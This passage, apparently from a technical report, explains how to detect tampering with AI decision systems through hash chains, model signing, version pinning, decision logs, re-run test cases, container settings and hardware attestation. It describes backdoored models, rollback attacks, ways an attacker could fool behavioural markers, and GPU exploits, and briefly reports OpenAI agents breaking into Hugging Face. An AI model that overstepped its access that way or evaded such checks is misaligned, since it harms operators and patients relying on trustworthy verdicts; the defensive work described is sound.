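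| Entry | Original reading | Original link | Altered reading | Recomputed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 05 | 250 | 65 |
| 2 | 110 | 25 | 110 | 05 |
| 3 | 95 | 70 | 95 | 10 |

All three links change, although two of the readings do not. The first mismatch shows where the tampering began. This rule is too weak for real use because changing 90 to 190 would leave every link unchanged. A cryptographic hash makes such a substitute impractical to find.

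An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every link. Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues (2016), in *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop*, address this for a medical decision-support database whose own administrator might be the attacker. Each link is

w_i = H(w_(i−1) ‖ D_i ‖ t_i ‖ r_i)

where H is the hash function, D_i is the logged change, t_i is its time, and ‖ means joining the items together. The last item, r_i, comes from a random-number generator whose starting value only a trusted outsider knows. Without it, the administrator cannot compute valid links for an altered log.

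To check the database, the outsider starts from a trusted backup, repeats the logged changes in order and recomputes the links. The outsider then compares the result with the live database bit by bit, which exposes edits made directly in the files without going through the log. The check also detects restoring the whole database to an earlier state, because the random-number generator has since advanced. The design requires modifying the database software so that the administrator never sees the random numbers, and the outsider must have no stake in the data.

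Checking a single record in a hash chain means recomputing every link since the last trusted point. A Merkle tree is quicker because it hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Someone who has the root can check any one of eight records using three other hashes from the tree, and any one of a million records using 20, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. A clinic could therefore check a patient's record each time the model reads it. The clinic has to sign the root or keep it where an intruder can't change it. A signed root also needs a date or a counter, because otherwise an intruder could restore an old database together with its old root.

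Neither structure prevents an edit. If an auditor checks a chain once a night, the model may use a false record all day. A hash does not contain the original value, so restoring that value requires a backup. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and changes an income through the lender's normal software, the chain will record the change as a valid entry. The entry records which account made the change and when, but someone still has to read the log and question the change.

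The chain also can't show that a record was true when it was first entered. Kieseberg and colleagues assume that doctors enter correct data. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the program that writes a log falsifies it. They added a hash chain to the log of a program that runs an AI coding assistant, then made the program leave out one of the assistant's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the program wrote it.

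A second log, kept outside the program, was much more useful. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs and, in one set of tests, detected 64 of 66 altered records with no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In a separate set, human readers who had only the first log identified 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of clean ones. These were software tasks, but the same comparison could work in a clinic. If the camera kept its own list of photographs and their hashes, staff could compare it with the archive and find any photograph that someone had added, removed or changed.

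### False data with a valid signature

A signature protects data only from the moment of signing. If the scanner in the CT-GAN experiment had signed its images, an edit on the way to the hospital's server would have invalidated the signature. For scanners that can't sign, Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal to connect a small computer that signs each image and forwards it to the archive. An attacker between the scanner and this computer could still get a falsified scan signed. Malicious software on the scanner could alter the image before either device signed it.

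The measurement can also be wrong without any malicious software. If a patient has sugar on a fingertip, the meter will sign a falsely high glucose reading. A signature will also link a photograph to the wrong person if the technician selects the wrong patient at the camera.

An attacker who steals a private key can sign anything with it. According to DICOM's Creator profile, service or installation engineers typically set up a machine's key when configuring it, so whoever copies the configuration may obtain the key. If a hospital's software accepts every certificate from one authority, a thief could use a viewing workstation's key to sign an altered CT scan. The software should therefore check that the signer is the scanner named in the image. The FDA recommends that breaking into one device should never reveal the keys of others, and warns manufacturers against deriving keys from serial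 numbers.

When a hospital discovers that a signing key has been stolen, it can revoke the key's certificate, but it must then decide which existing signatures to trust. The date inside a DICOM signature does not help, because the signer sets it and a thief can choose an earlier one. A certified timestamp, in which an independent service signs the image's signature together with the current time, would show which signatures existed before the theft. DICOM permits these timestamps but does not require them.

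Timestamps also help because certificates expire after a few years, while hospitals may keep images for decades. ISO's *Health informatics — Public key infrastructure — Part 4* (2026) specifies signature formats for preserving health records over such periods. Timestamps expire too, so an archive has to keep renewing them.

### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

The FDA's current guidance, dated February 2026, replaces a version of 27 June 2025. It recommends that devices verify the integrity of all incoming data, both in transit and in storage, and protect critical settings. For example, it recommends that manufacturers make it possible to verify the authenticity of data sent between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. It also tells manufacturers not to use cyclic redundancy checks, a common kind of checksum, as a security control. The guidance notes that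 cryptography "do[es] not verify data validity", so it recommends checking separately that values fall within safe limits.

The guidance is not binding. The law behind it, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, requires manufacturers of devices with software that can connect to the internet to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, but it does not specifically require signed inputs. The guidance can still affect whether a product reaches the market. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the agency would probably not find the product equivalent to an existing one.

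A manufacturer that supports DICOM signatures may find that the standard conflicts with FDA advice. The standard requires software that checks signatures to handle all the permitted hash functions, including MD5. The FDA advises manufacturers not to implement deprecated algorithms, and to consult it about any with "legacy use" status before submitting an application. Supporting MD5 only for old images would reduce the risk.

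In the European Union, the main provision is Article 15(5) of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting security flaws. Replacing a scan to change a verdict seems to fit that description. The article names attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it does not mention signatures or edited case records, and it requires measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" without prescribing them. It is also unclear how far the duty extends to a hospital's image archive, which the model's developer usually neither builds nor runs.

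These duties do not apply yet because an amendment to the Act postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the amendment to 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

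## Signed model files, pinned versions and re-run test cases

A clinic that checks the signature on every photograph can still give wrong verdicts if someone has replaced the model's files. It also needs to check that the files are the ones it approved, and to test the model's behaviour in case something outside those files has changed.

### A checksum stored beside the file

Publishers often release a model's weights with a text file containing their SHA-256 hash. The operator's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker who can overwrite the weights can usually replace a hash stored in the same folder too. Some software appends the hash to the weights file, which is tidier but just as easy to forge.

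The comparison works against an attacker only if the expected hash is stored somewhere the attacker can't write. A clinic with one model could record it in the approval document and keep that document on a system that the model server's administrators can't edit. This becomes laborious for a hospital with many models, each with its own updates. With signatures, the hospital only has to know which publishers it trusts and how to recognise them. But the software has to refuse unsigned files, because some checking scripts verify a signature if they find one and carry on if they don't, so an attacker can get past them by deleting it, as with signed scans.

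### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature file lists the model's files and their hashes, and includes one digital signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights.

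Signing the list as a whole prevents an attacker from mixing versions. Suppose a publisher signed each file separately, and version 3 of a letter-sorting model numbers its departments differently from version 2. An attacker could pair version 2's label file with version 3's weights. Both signatures would verify, but letters would go to the wrong departments. With a single signed list, the old label file would not match the hash recorded for version 3.

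A publisher can sign with a private key that it keeps for years, or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the person or automated process that trained the model proves its identity through an existing login, after which Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, but only if someone checks the log. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells publishers to watch it for unexpected uses of their identity.

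The operator must decide in advance whose signatures to accept, because an attacker can validly sign a falsified model with their own account. The checking software compares the signer with the operator's policy, verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on disc and compares it with the signed list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests that model-sharing sites could also reject files added to a model but not listed. An operator should do the same, because a program might load an extra settings file that no hash covers.

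These checks have to happen before the model loads, because many older models use Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run whatever code its author put in it. According to tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), researchers have found hundreds of models on public sites that attacked users' computers in this way, and have removed them. If the check runs hours before loading, an intruder has time to swap the files, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking immediately before the program reads the model from disc into memory. Changes after that point need run-time checks.

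Signing also protects operators if the site that distributes a model is compromised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. A later account, Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reported that the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets.

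The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model. This holds if the publisher signs the model and the operator checks for that publisher's identity. It is less clear when a model-sharing site signs on the publisher's behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle in which models were signed automatically during upload, based on the uploader's Kaggle identity. An intruder who controlled such a site's login system could obtain certificates in any uploader's name. The public log would still record the false signatures, but many small publishers would probably never read it.

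### Hashing time and adoption

Hashing takes time because the computer has to read every byte. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), an ordinary processor can need several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100-gigabyte model. An eye-screening network with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, a thousandth of that, so hashing it should take well under a second. For a model of this size, hashing time is no reason for a clinic or lender to skip the check at each start.

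For large models, software can hash several files at once, or split big files and hash the pieces in parallel. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* mentions hashing on graphics cards only as a future possibility for the OMS software. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor, instead puts the weights in a Merkle tree and has the operating system verify every block against the root hash each time it is read. This spreads the delay across the reads and leaves no gap between checking a block and using it, but it doesn't protect the weights once they are in memory.

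Few publishers seem to sign their models. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, making NGC the first major site to offer signed models at scale. OpenSSF says its signing format is also integrated into Kaggle, but the integration it describes in detail is a prototype. In October 2025, the signing software was still marked "alpha", an early stage of development. The engineer behind tianpan.co wrote in July 2026 that the tools exist but most teams haven't noticed that they need them. That is one person's impression, and a survey might find otherwise.

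### What the signed list has to cover

An OMS signature can cover any file, and Maruseac and colleagues mention configuration files and tokenizers alongside weights. But the publisher signs a folder, and some settings that determine a verdict are usually stored outside it. The table shows where operators tend to keep each part and how to include it in a signature.

| Part of the model artefact | Where operators tend to keep it | How to cover it |
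|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | The model's folder | The publisher's list already includes them |
| Label order | A small file in the same folder | The publisher's list, if it includes every file |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The same folder, or inside the weights file | The publisher's list |
| Preprocessing constants, such as the number that divides income | The application's code | Move them to a file and sign it |
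| Decision threshold | A settings file or administration console | Move it to a file and sign it |
| Fixed instructions to a language model | The application's settings | Move them to a file and sign it |

Publishers can't sign a threshold that each clinic chooses, but the clinic can sign a second list that contains the publisher's files and its own settings. Its software must then read the threshold from the signed file. If the program still takes the threshold from the administration console, that setting will determine who gets a referral, even though the signature verifies. The operator should also know which files the signing software leaves out. By default, for example, Sigstore's software skips the files that the version-control program Git uses for its own records.

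Conversion causes a similar problem, because a compressed model doesn't match the original's hash. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links the compressed file to its original and lists the largest rounding error in each layer. Unusually large errors could reveal an edit made during compression, but an edit no bigger than ordinary rounding would go undetected.

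### A valid signature on a bad model

A signature does not show that the model was sound when someone signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. If an employee plants a backdoor the day before release, the signature will cover the backdoored model, and the file will pass verification.

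Signing earlier narrows this gap. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature can't reveal a change between training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which would expose such a change. Short-lived certificates also help, because a stolen one soon expires. But an intruder inside the training system, like the one in SolarWinds' software build system, can still use a compromised process to request a genuine certificate and sign the altered model with it.

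A publisher can also sign claims about a model, for example that it reached a certain score on a named test. The operator then knows who made the claim and can stop trusting that publisher if the claim proves false. But the claim could be true of a tampered model, since a backdoor may barely affect test scores.

### Pinned versions

Pinning means naming the exact version of a model that the software may use. A name such as "eye-model-latest" doesn't do this, because the publisher can attach it to different files next month. Even a version number is reliable only if the publisher never reuses it. The safest pin is the hash of the signed list, because a hash identifies one set of files. The operator has to protect the pin as carefully as the threshold, since an attacker who can edit both the pin and the files can make altered files pass the check.

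Customers of a commercial model usually can't pin it by hash because they never receive the weights. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, used a Claude model through a command-line program and recorded the full model name instead of the short alias, so that later tests would request the same model name. The provider could still change the weights behind that name.

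The experiment also shows why operators should pin the settings around a model. In early runs, the command-line program picked up configuration from the computer it ran on, and two untampered answers to the same question differed almost as much as answers to unrelated questions. A test for tampering wrongly rejected 15.6% of untampered repeats. After Alimoğlu pinned the instructions, that rate fell to 2.2%.

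### Decision logs

A pinned hash is much more useful if the software records it with every verdict. Suppose a lender discovers in June that someone altered its model sometime that spring. If each log entry includes the hash of the signed list, the lender can search for entries with an unapproved hash and decide those applications again. Without the hashes, it would have to reconsider every decision made since it last checked the files.

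Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026), in *Audit-as-code*, define traceability as the ability to recover the exact model hash, training run and preprocessing history behind a prediction. They also keep the pass marks for their release checks in a versioned file, so a reviewer can see any change by comparing versions. A lender could do the same with its decision threshold, so that an unexplained change from 0.50 to 0.4256 would stand out.

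Sharif proposes that the system sign a log entry for every output. Each entry contains hashes of the input, the output and the weights, along with the model version, the time and a sequence number. The input hash shows which version of a case record the model received, and a missing sequence number reveals a deleted entry. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no deployed system did this. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that writes internet standards, and it expired in October 2026.

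The program has to compute the hash it logs from the files it loaded. If it instead copies the approved hash from its settings, it will log a tampered model's verdicts under the approved version. An independent second log is still worth keeping, as it is for case records.

### Withdrawn versions and rollback

Publishers sometimes have to withdraw a version. Suppose version 4 of the eye-screening model, signed in January, misses disease in photographs from a new camera, and version 5 fixes this in June. An intruder who wants patients to lose referrals could copy version 4 back into the clinic's folder with its original signature. The files are genuine, so they will pass a check of the signature and the signer's identity. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. It resembles replaying an old glucose reading, but the model will keep missing disease until someone notices that the version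 is old.

An expired certificate does not prevent an attacker from reinstalling an older signed model, such as version 4. Sigstore designed its signatures to remain verifiable after the short-lived certificate expires, because otherwise every model would become unusable within hours of release. The public log doesn't prevent it either, since version 4's entry is still there and correct.

Pinning to the hash of version 5 stops the attack as long as the intruder can't change the pin. The loading program could also remember the highest version number it has run and refuse anything lower. That number would have to be part of the signed content, and OMS had no built-in field for it when Maruseac and colleagues announced the format, though they planned to add one. Alternatively, the publisher could issue a signed notice every week or so naming the current version. The clinic's software would refuse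 to run a model unless a recent notice named it, so an intruder couldn't reuse an old notice. But the clinic's screening would stop if the publisher's server failed or the publisher went out of business.

Operators also sometimes need to return to an older version, for example when an update turns out to be worse. A rule that forbids every older version would then keep the clinic on the bad one. It is better to allow a rollback only with a new signature from someone authorised to approve it, which leaves a record of who decided and when.

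Under Sharif's draft, if the signing key is revoked, customers must reject every output signed with it, including correct outputs from before the key was stolen. A list of withdrawn model hashes affects only the bad versions, but it has to reach every operator, including clinics whose computers are seldom online.

Some models keep learning while in use, so there is no fixed file to pin. For these, Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a hash chain of versions:

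h_t = Hash(W_t ‖ h_(t−1) ‖ Hash(B_t))

Here W_t is the weights after update t and B_t is the data used in that update. As with the hash chains for case records, an auditor has to keep the latest value. If an intruder restores an old set of weights, they won't match the value the auditor kept.

### Re-running known cases

File checks cover only the parts that someone thought to list. An operator can also re-run old cases with known verdicts through the deployed system and check that the verdicts match. This tests the weights, threshold, preprocessing and program together, provided the cases go through the live system and not a clean copy. It can also detect damage in memory, which a check of the files on disc would miss.

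If tampering changes a share f of verdicts and the operator re-runs n cases drawn at random, the chance that at least one verdict changes is

1 − (1 − f)^n

because each case has a probability of 1 − f of staying the same. The table gives the results for 300 cases.

| Flip rate | Chance that 300 cases reveal the change | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
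| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 6% | 14,978 |

The last row shows the lender with the broker backdoor, where the operator would need about 15,000 random cases for a reasonable chance of noticing it. Re-running old cases won't reveal the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger, no matter how many there are.

Running the same 300 test cases every day does not improve the chance of catching a change they missed the first time. With 300 new cases each day, the chance of catching the change that alters 0.02% of verdicts would reach 95% after about 50 days. The new cases need trustworthy verdicts for comparison, which could come from a clean copy of the model on a separate machine.

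Comparing scores reveals more tampering than comparing verdicts, because a single test case is enough to expose an altered bias. An altered threshold, however, changes only the verdicts. Many remote services return only the verdict, partly because detailed scores make a model easier to copy.

### Choosing better test cases

When only verdicts are available, the operator can choose test cases whose verdicts flip easily. In the lender's model, an applicant with no missed payments and one year in the job needs a monthly income of $2,375 to get a loan. If two invented applicants match this description but earn $2,374 and $2,376, the approved model declines the first and approves the second, each by a margin of 0.0008. Raising the bias or lowering the threshold even slightly flips the first verdict, and the opposite changes flip the second. Changing the number that divides income also flips one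 of them. These two cases detect such changes more reliably than hundreds of random ones, but they would not reveal the broker edit because neither application came through the broker.

Le Merrer and Trédan developed this idea for neural networks in TamperNN, where they call the test inputs markers. One method slightly distorts ordinary images until the verdict only just changes, which places them near a boundary. Another randomly shifts all the weights a little and keeps the images whose verdicts change. A third uses images of random black and white dots, on the theory that training hardly constrains the model's answers to them, so tampering easily changes those answers.

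The researchers tested the methods on three networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 100 markers at a time. The changes to the networks included converting the weights to lower precision, setting small weights to zero and training briefly on new data. Fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed class under any of these changes. Images near the boundary were the best markers on average, and in one network 79% of them changed class after the researchers set small weights to zero.

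They also tested a digit recogniser with a backdoor. About 5% of ordinary images changed class, compared with about 45% of the random-dot images. By the formula above, ten ordinary images would reveal the tampering about 42% of the time, and ten random-dot images more than 99% of the time. A backdoor can therefore move boundaries far from the trigger, so the operator has a chance of finding it without knowing the trigger, whereas the broker edit would leave no such changes to find.

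The markers also missed some changes. When the researchers set only the smallest weights to zero, the network's accuracy changed by 0.02 percentage points, but none of the 100 markers changed class with either method. When they made a still smaller change, none of the 10,000 test images revealed it. Nagaraj proves more generally that any behavioural test ignores differences below some size, so there is always a range of weight changes too small for it to detect. The proof does not establish how large this range is, and tiny changes will usually flip few verdicts. Nagaraj concludes that operators still need to inspect the weights directly from time to time.

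Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the attacker doesn't know the markers. An attacker who knew them could adjust the altered model until it gave the correct outputs for them, or send them to a clean copy. Random dots are therefore a weak choice, because a program can easily tell them from photographs of eyes. Nagaraj has the company and an outside auditor jointly hold the reference cases, which is risky if the company itself is hiding changes, as in the second half of the paper.

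Authorised changes can also alter the verdicts on precise markers. Converting the lender's weights to 8-bit integers would raise the score of the applicant on $2,374 to about 0.009 and turn the refusal into an approval. The operator therefore has to record new expected verdicts after each approved update.

### Marks in tree models

The leaf edits that Zhao and colleagues use to mark tree models produce test cases of the same kind. They call the result a signature, but it is not a digital signature because it involves no private key. The model's owner chooses which of the nearly tied inputs switch class, keeps those inputs secret, and later checks that a deployed copy still gives the same pattern of answers. Twenty inputs, each switched or left alone, allow more than a million patterns, so every customer can have a different one.

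The method finds suitable inputs from the trees alone, without training data, and took seconds on most of the 20 public datasets tested. The researchers report that marking changed at most 0.08% of verdicts on test data. Their own counts work out to slightly higher rates, including 0.14% on one dataset (9 of 6,621 verdicts) and 0.22% on another (1 of 462). These changes are small, but a lender would want to know that marking itself flips a few verdicts that were close to a tie.

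To test the marks, the group added new trees to models for five of the datasets or removed the last few. Between 25% and 75% of the secret inputs then gave a different answer, so the check detected the tampering in every case. But adding or removing trees affects nearly every input, and the group did not test an edit to a single leaf, which the check would detect only if one of the secret inputs reached that leaf. All 20 datasets had at least three classes, so it is unknown how well the method works for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals.

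### Outputs that vary between runs

These comparisons assume that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same input. This is nearly true of a small classifier on fixed hardware and software. Language models often word their answers differently from one run to the next, so the operator has to decide how much difference is normal.

Alimoğlu measured this with questions from a public collection. A program scored how far apart two answers were in meaning, with 0 for identical answers. The test accepted an answer if its median distance from several new runs was at most 0.608. Alimoğlu chose this limit on 15 questions and tried it on another 15. The test accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from other questions.

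Confident wrong answers to the right question were much harder to catch. With five new runs per question, the test accepted 27 of 29 such answers. One accepted answer reversed the order of two American Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115, while genuine repeat runs were typically 0.088 apart. The score evidently depended mostly on an answer's topic and little on whether the answer was true. More runs did not help, because they only made the measurement of the same small distance more precise.

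Alimoğlu got better results by setting the limit separately for each question, based on how much the new runs differed from each other, so a question that always got the same answer had a strict limit. This caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones. With three runs per question instead of five, it wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. The samples are small, and an attacker who knew the rule still got 4 of 15 false answers through.

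A hospital or lender can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing verdicts instead of wording, but verdicts vary too. In the test of Jev described earlier, 1.4% of its correct decisions changed when the same query was repeated. At that rate, even without tampering, an operator who re-runs 300 cases should expect about four changed verdicts. Tampering that flips another 1% would add about three, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss would take roughly 2,000 cases, compared with about 300 for a model that never varies.

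## Containers and attested hardware

Alimoğlu's test program would probably not have picked up its computer's configuration if it had run in a container. A container packages a program with its dependencies and isolates it from other programs on the same operating system. The eye clinic's container would include its own settings and copy of the library that shrinks photographs, whatever other software the machine has.

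### What a container fixes and what it shares

A container starts from an image, a stored snapshot of the files that the program needs. Images do not change once built, so every container created from the same image begins with identical files (*Nix*, 2026). Suppose a new version of the photograph library rounds pixel values differently, and a patient close to the threshold loses a referral. A clinic that installs libraries directly on its server might get the new version in a routine update. With a container, the library changes only when someone builds and deploys a new image.

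A container normally also has its own file system, list of running programs and network connections, so an intruder who takes over the clinic's appointment program in one container can't simply open the model's folder in another.

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. They also share physical memory and the GPU driver, which operates the graphics card. Red Hat's *Kubernetes adoption, security, and market trends report 2024* (2024) warns that one vulnerability can therefore affect several containers, and that a flaw in the machine they run on can affect all of them. Rowhammer can cross between containers without a software flaw. The driver and the card also carry out the model's arithmetic, so the same container image can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

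A container runs whatever record and weights it receives. If someone swaps one patient's photograph for another's, the model still returns the other patient's verdict, and altered weights in a folder outside the container image still load as usual. Neither change affects the container image or its hash.

### Settings that protect integrity

Operators usually download container images from a registry, a server that stores them under a name and a tag, such as "eye-screening:2.1". The tag points to a list of the image's parts and their SHA-256 hashes. According to *EdgePier* (2021), the downloading software uses these hashes to verify the parts. This catches damaged downloads, but someone who can write to the registry can point the tag to a different list, and the parts on that list will also match their hashes. Operators should therefore pin the image by its digest, a hash that uniquely identifies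 it, as *Fixing Dockerfile Smells* (2022) explains.

The same applies to the base image a developer builds on. If the build instructions name a base image without a version, the software uses whichever one is currently tagged "latest". Rebuilding the lender's program a month later could then change its libraries, even though nobody at the lender has edited any code.

A digest does not identify who built the image. To check this, the software that starts containers can verify a signature and refuse any image that an approved builder has not signed. As with model files, the operator then does not need to record every new digest, but a rollback to an older signed image is still possible.

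*Mining Container Image Repositories for Software Configuration and Beyond* (2018) explains that each running container gets a writable layer on top of its image. An intruder who takes over the program could use this layer to edit the preprocessing code or the file of label names, and the image's digest would still match. Making the container's file system read-only blocks such edits. A program that needs temporary files can have a separate writable folder that contains no code or settings.

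The program should also run without administrator rights. An intruder who has those rights inside a container can make more kinds of request to the shared kernel, and so is more likely to find one that the kernel handles badly. Restricting graphics card and network access to the containers that need it limits the damage further.

An operator could store the weights inside the image, where the digest would cover them, but would then have to rebuild the image for every new version of the model. Many operators instead mount a folder from the host (the machine that runs the containers), which makes the folder visible inside the container. The program then has to verify the signed list of model files itself, just before loading them. Mounting the folder as read-only prevents an intruder inside the container from altering the weights, but it does not stop an administrator of the host from doing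 so. Startup settings also need checking, because a decision threshold passed to the container when it starts can override the one in the image.

There is little direct evidence on how many organisations do all this. A survey by the foundation behind Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, found that 82% of container users run it in production, up from 66% in 2023 (CNCF, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how carefully they run it. Red Hat reports that 56% of organisations plan to prioritise the security of their software supply chain over the next year or two.

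Figures on how often software is signed come mostly from public package sites. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that only about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, listed a signature, and a 2023 finding of a comparably low rate on Hugging Face. These figures are old, and they count what publishers sign, so they would not include a hospital that signs its own container images in a private registry.

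### Flaws in GPU container software

A container can use a graphics card only if the host gives it access. On machines with NVIDIA cards, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually sets up that access. The toolkit runs with high privileges while it sets up each container, so a flaw in it can let code inside a container escape to the host.

Three official or public records describe four such flaws. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists one from 2024. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces an NVIDIA bulletin on two more, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) covers the newest, published on 1 July 2026.

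| Flaw | Toolkit versions affected | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 1.16.1 and earlier, with default settings | Reach the host's files from a crafted image |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 1.17.7 and earlier | Run code with elevated permissions |
| CVE-2025-23267 | 1.17.7 and earlier | Tamper with data or disrupt the service, using a crafted image |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 1.19.0 and earlier | Run code, gain privileges and tamper with data |

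NVIDIA rated CVE-2025-23266 as critical (9.0 out of 10). The 2024 and 2026 flaws both leave a gap between checking something and using it, like the gap that lets an intruder swap a model file after its signature check. For the 2025 flaws, NVIDIA advised operators to install an update or switch off one optional set-up step. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no acceptable workaround for the 2026 flaw, so operators need version 1.19.1 or later.

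To exploit flaws like these, an attacker generally has to get a container running on the victim's machine. This is easy on a service that rents graphics cards to many customers. The security firm Wiz, whose researchers found CVE-2025-23266, had earlier shown that similar flaws gave access to customers' sensitive data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. A clinic that runs only its own signed images on its own server is much less exposed. But an attacker who escapes to the host with enough privileges can edit the mounted weights and restart any container, so the read-only settings no longer help.

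### GPUBreach

GPUBreach used Rowhammer to corrupt an NVIDIA RTX A6000 card's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. An ordinary program could then read and write all the card's memory, including other users' data, without any flaw in the container software. Finding suitable weak memory cells took about three hours per cell, and the attack itself then took less than 20 seconds.

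With this access, the researchers changed one instruction in a mathematics library that NVIDIA's software had loaded into the card's memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were still correct, so hashing them would not have revealed the change, and *GPUBreach* calls it hard to detect for that reason. Re-running a few cases with known answers would still expose a model that is nearly always wrong.

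The researchers also exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to gain full control of the host, so containers that share a graphics card would not have stopped the attack. The attack worked even though the IOMMU, a hardware component that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach, was switched on.

As with GPUHammer, the attacker must be able to run code on the card, and error-correcting memory (ECC) must be off. ECC is often off because it can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. Two cloud providers that the researchers checked had it off by default. The researchers list the attack's effect as unknown when the card's hardware partitioning or its confidential computing mode is on.

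In April 2026, the security team of a US research computing network advised its members to turn on ECC, update their drivers, limit access to graphics cards and avoid sharing them between customers (OSG, 2026). NVIDIA revised its guidance after GPUThor, which can defeat ECC. In the new version, which OSG summarised in August, NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation and warns that neither ECC alone nor a driver update is a complete defence. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host, but that claim calls for caution because GPUBreach reached the host with the IOMMU on. Renting a whole card stops GPUHammer and also removes the main precondition for GPUThor and GPUBreach.

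### What attestation adds

On a rented server, the provider's administrators control the host, so they can read and change a container's memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The model runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys the host never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the graphics card, though coverage varies by card. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other cards, and that the generation after it encrypts both.

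Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software it has loaded. When the clinic's virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that the machine boots from. On request, it signs a report containing this hash, known as the launch measurement. The graphics card signs a second report, which *PAL\*M* (2026) describes as covering the card's configuration, including its startup code, its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.

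NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks these reports by verifying their signatures and comparing the measurements with known good values. The clinic can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only if the check succeeds, so a machine found to be running altered software can't decrypt the model. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup, so it does not detect later changes to the software.

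*C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, explains that the launch measurement doesn't cover the container image because the machine downloads the image only after it has started. *C8s* closes this gap in three ways. The measured software can include a list of permitted image digests, which gives the strongest guarantee, but the software must be rebuilt whenever the list changes. It can instead accept any image that the customer has authorised with a signing key. The third option is to encrypt the image and release the key only to a correctly measured machine.

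The same reasoning applies to the model files, as the table shows.

| Part of the system | Does the image's digest cover it? | Does attestation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program code and libraries | Yes | Only if the measured software checks the image |
| Operating-system kernel | No | Yes |
| Graphics card's firmware and mode | No | Yes |
| Weights and threshold | Only if the program reads them from the image | Only if the measured software checks them |
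| Case record | No | No |
| Changes in memory after startup | No | No, though memory encryption makes some of them harder |

### The cost for inference

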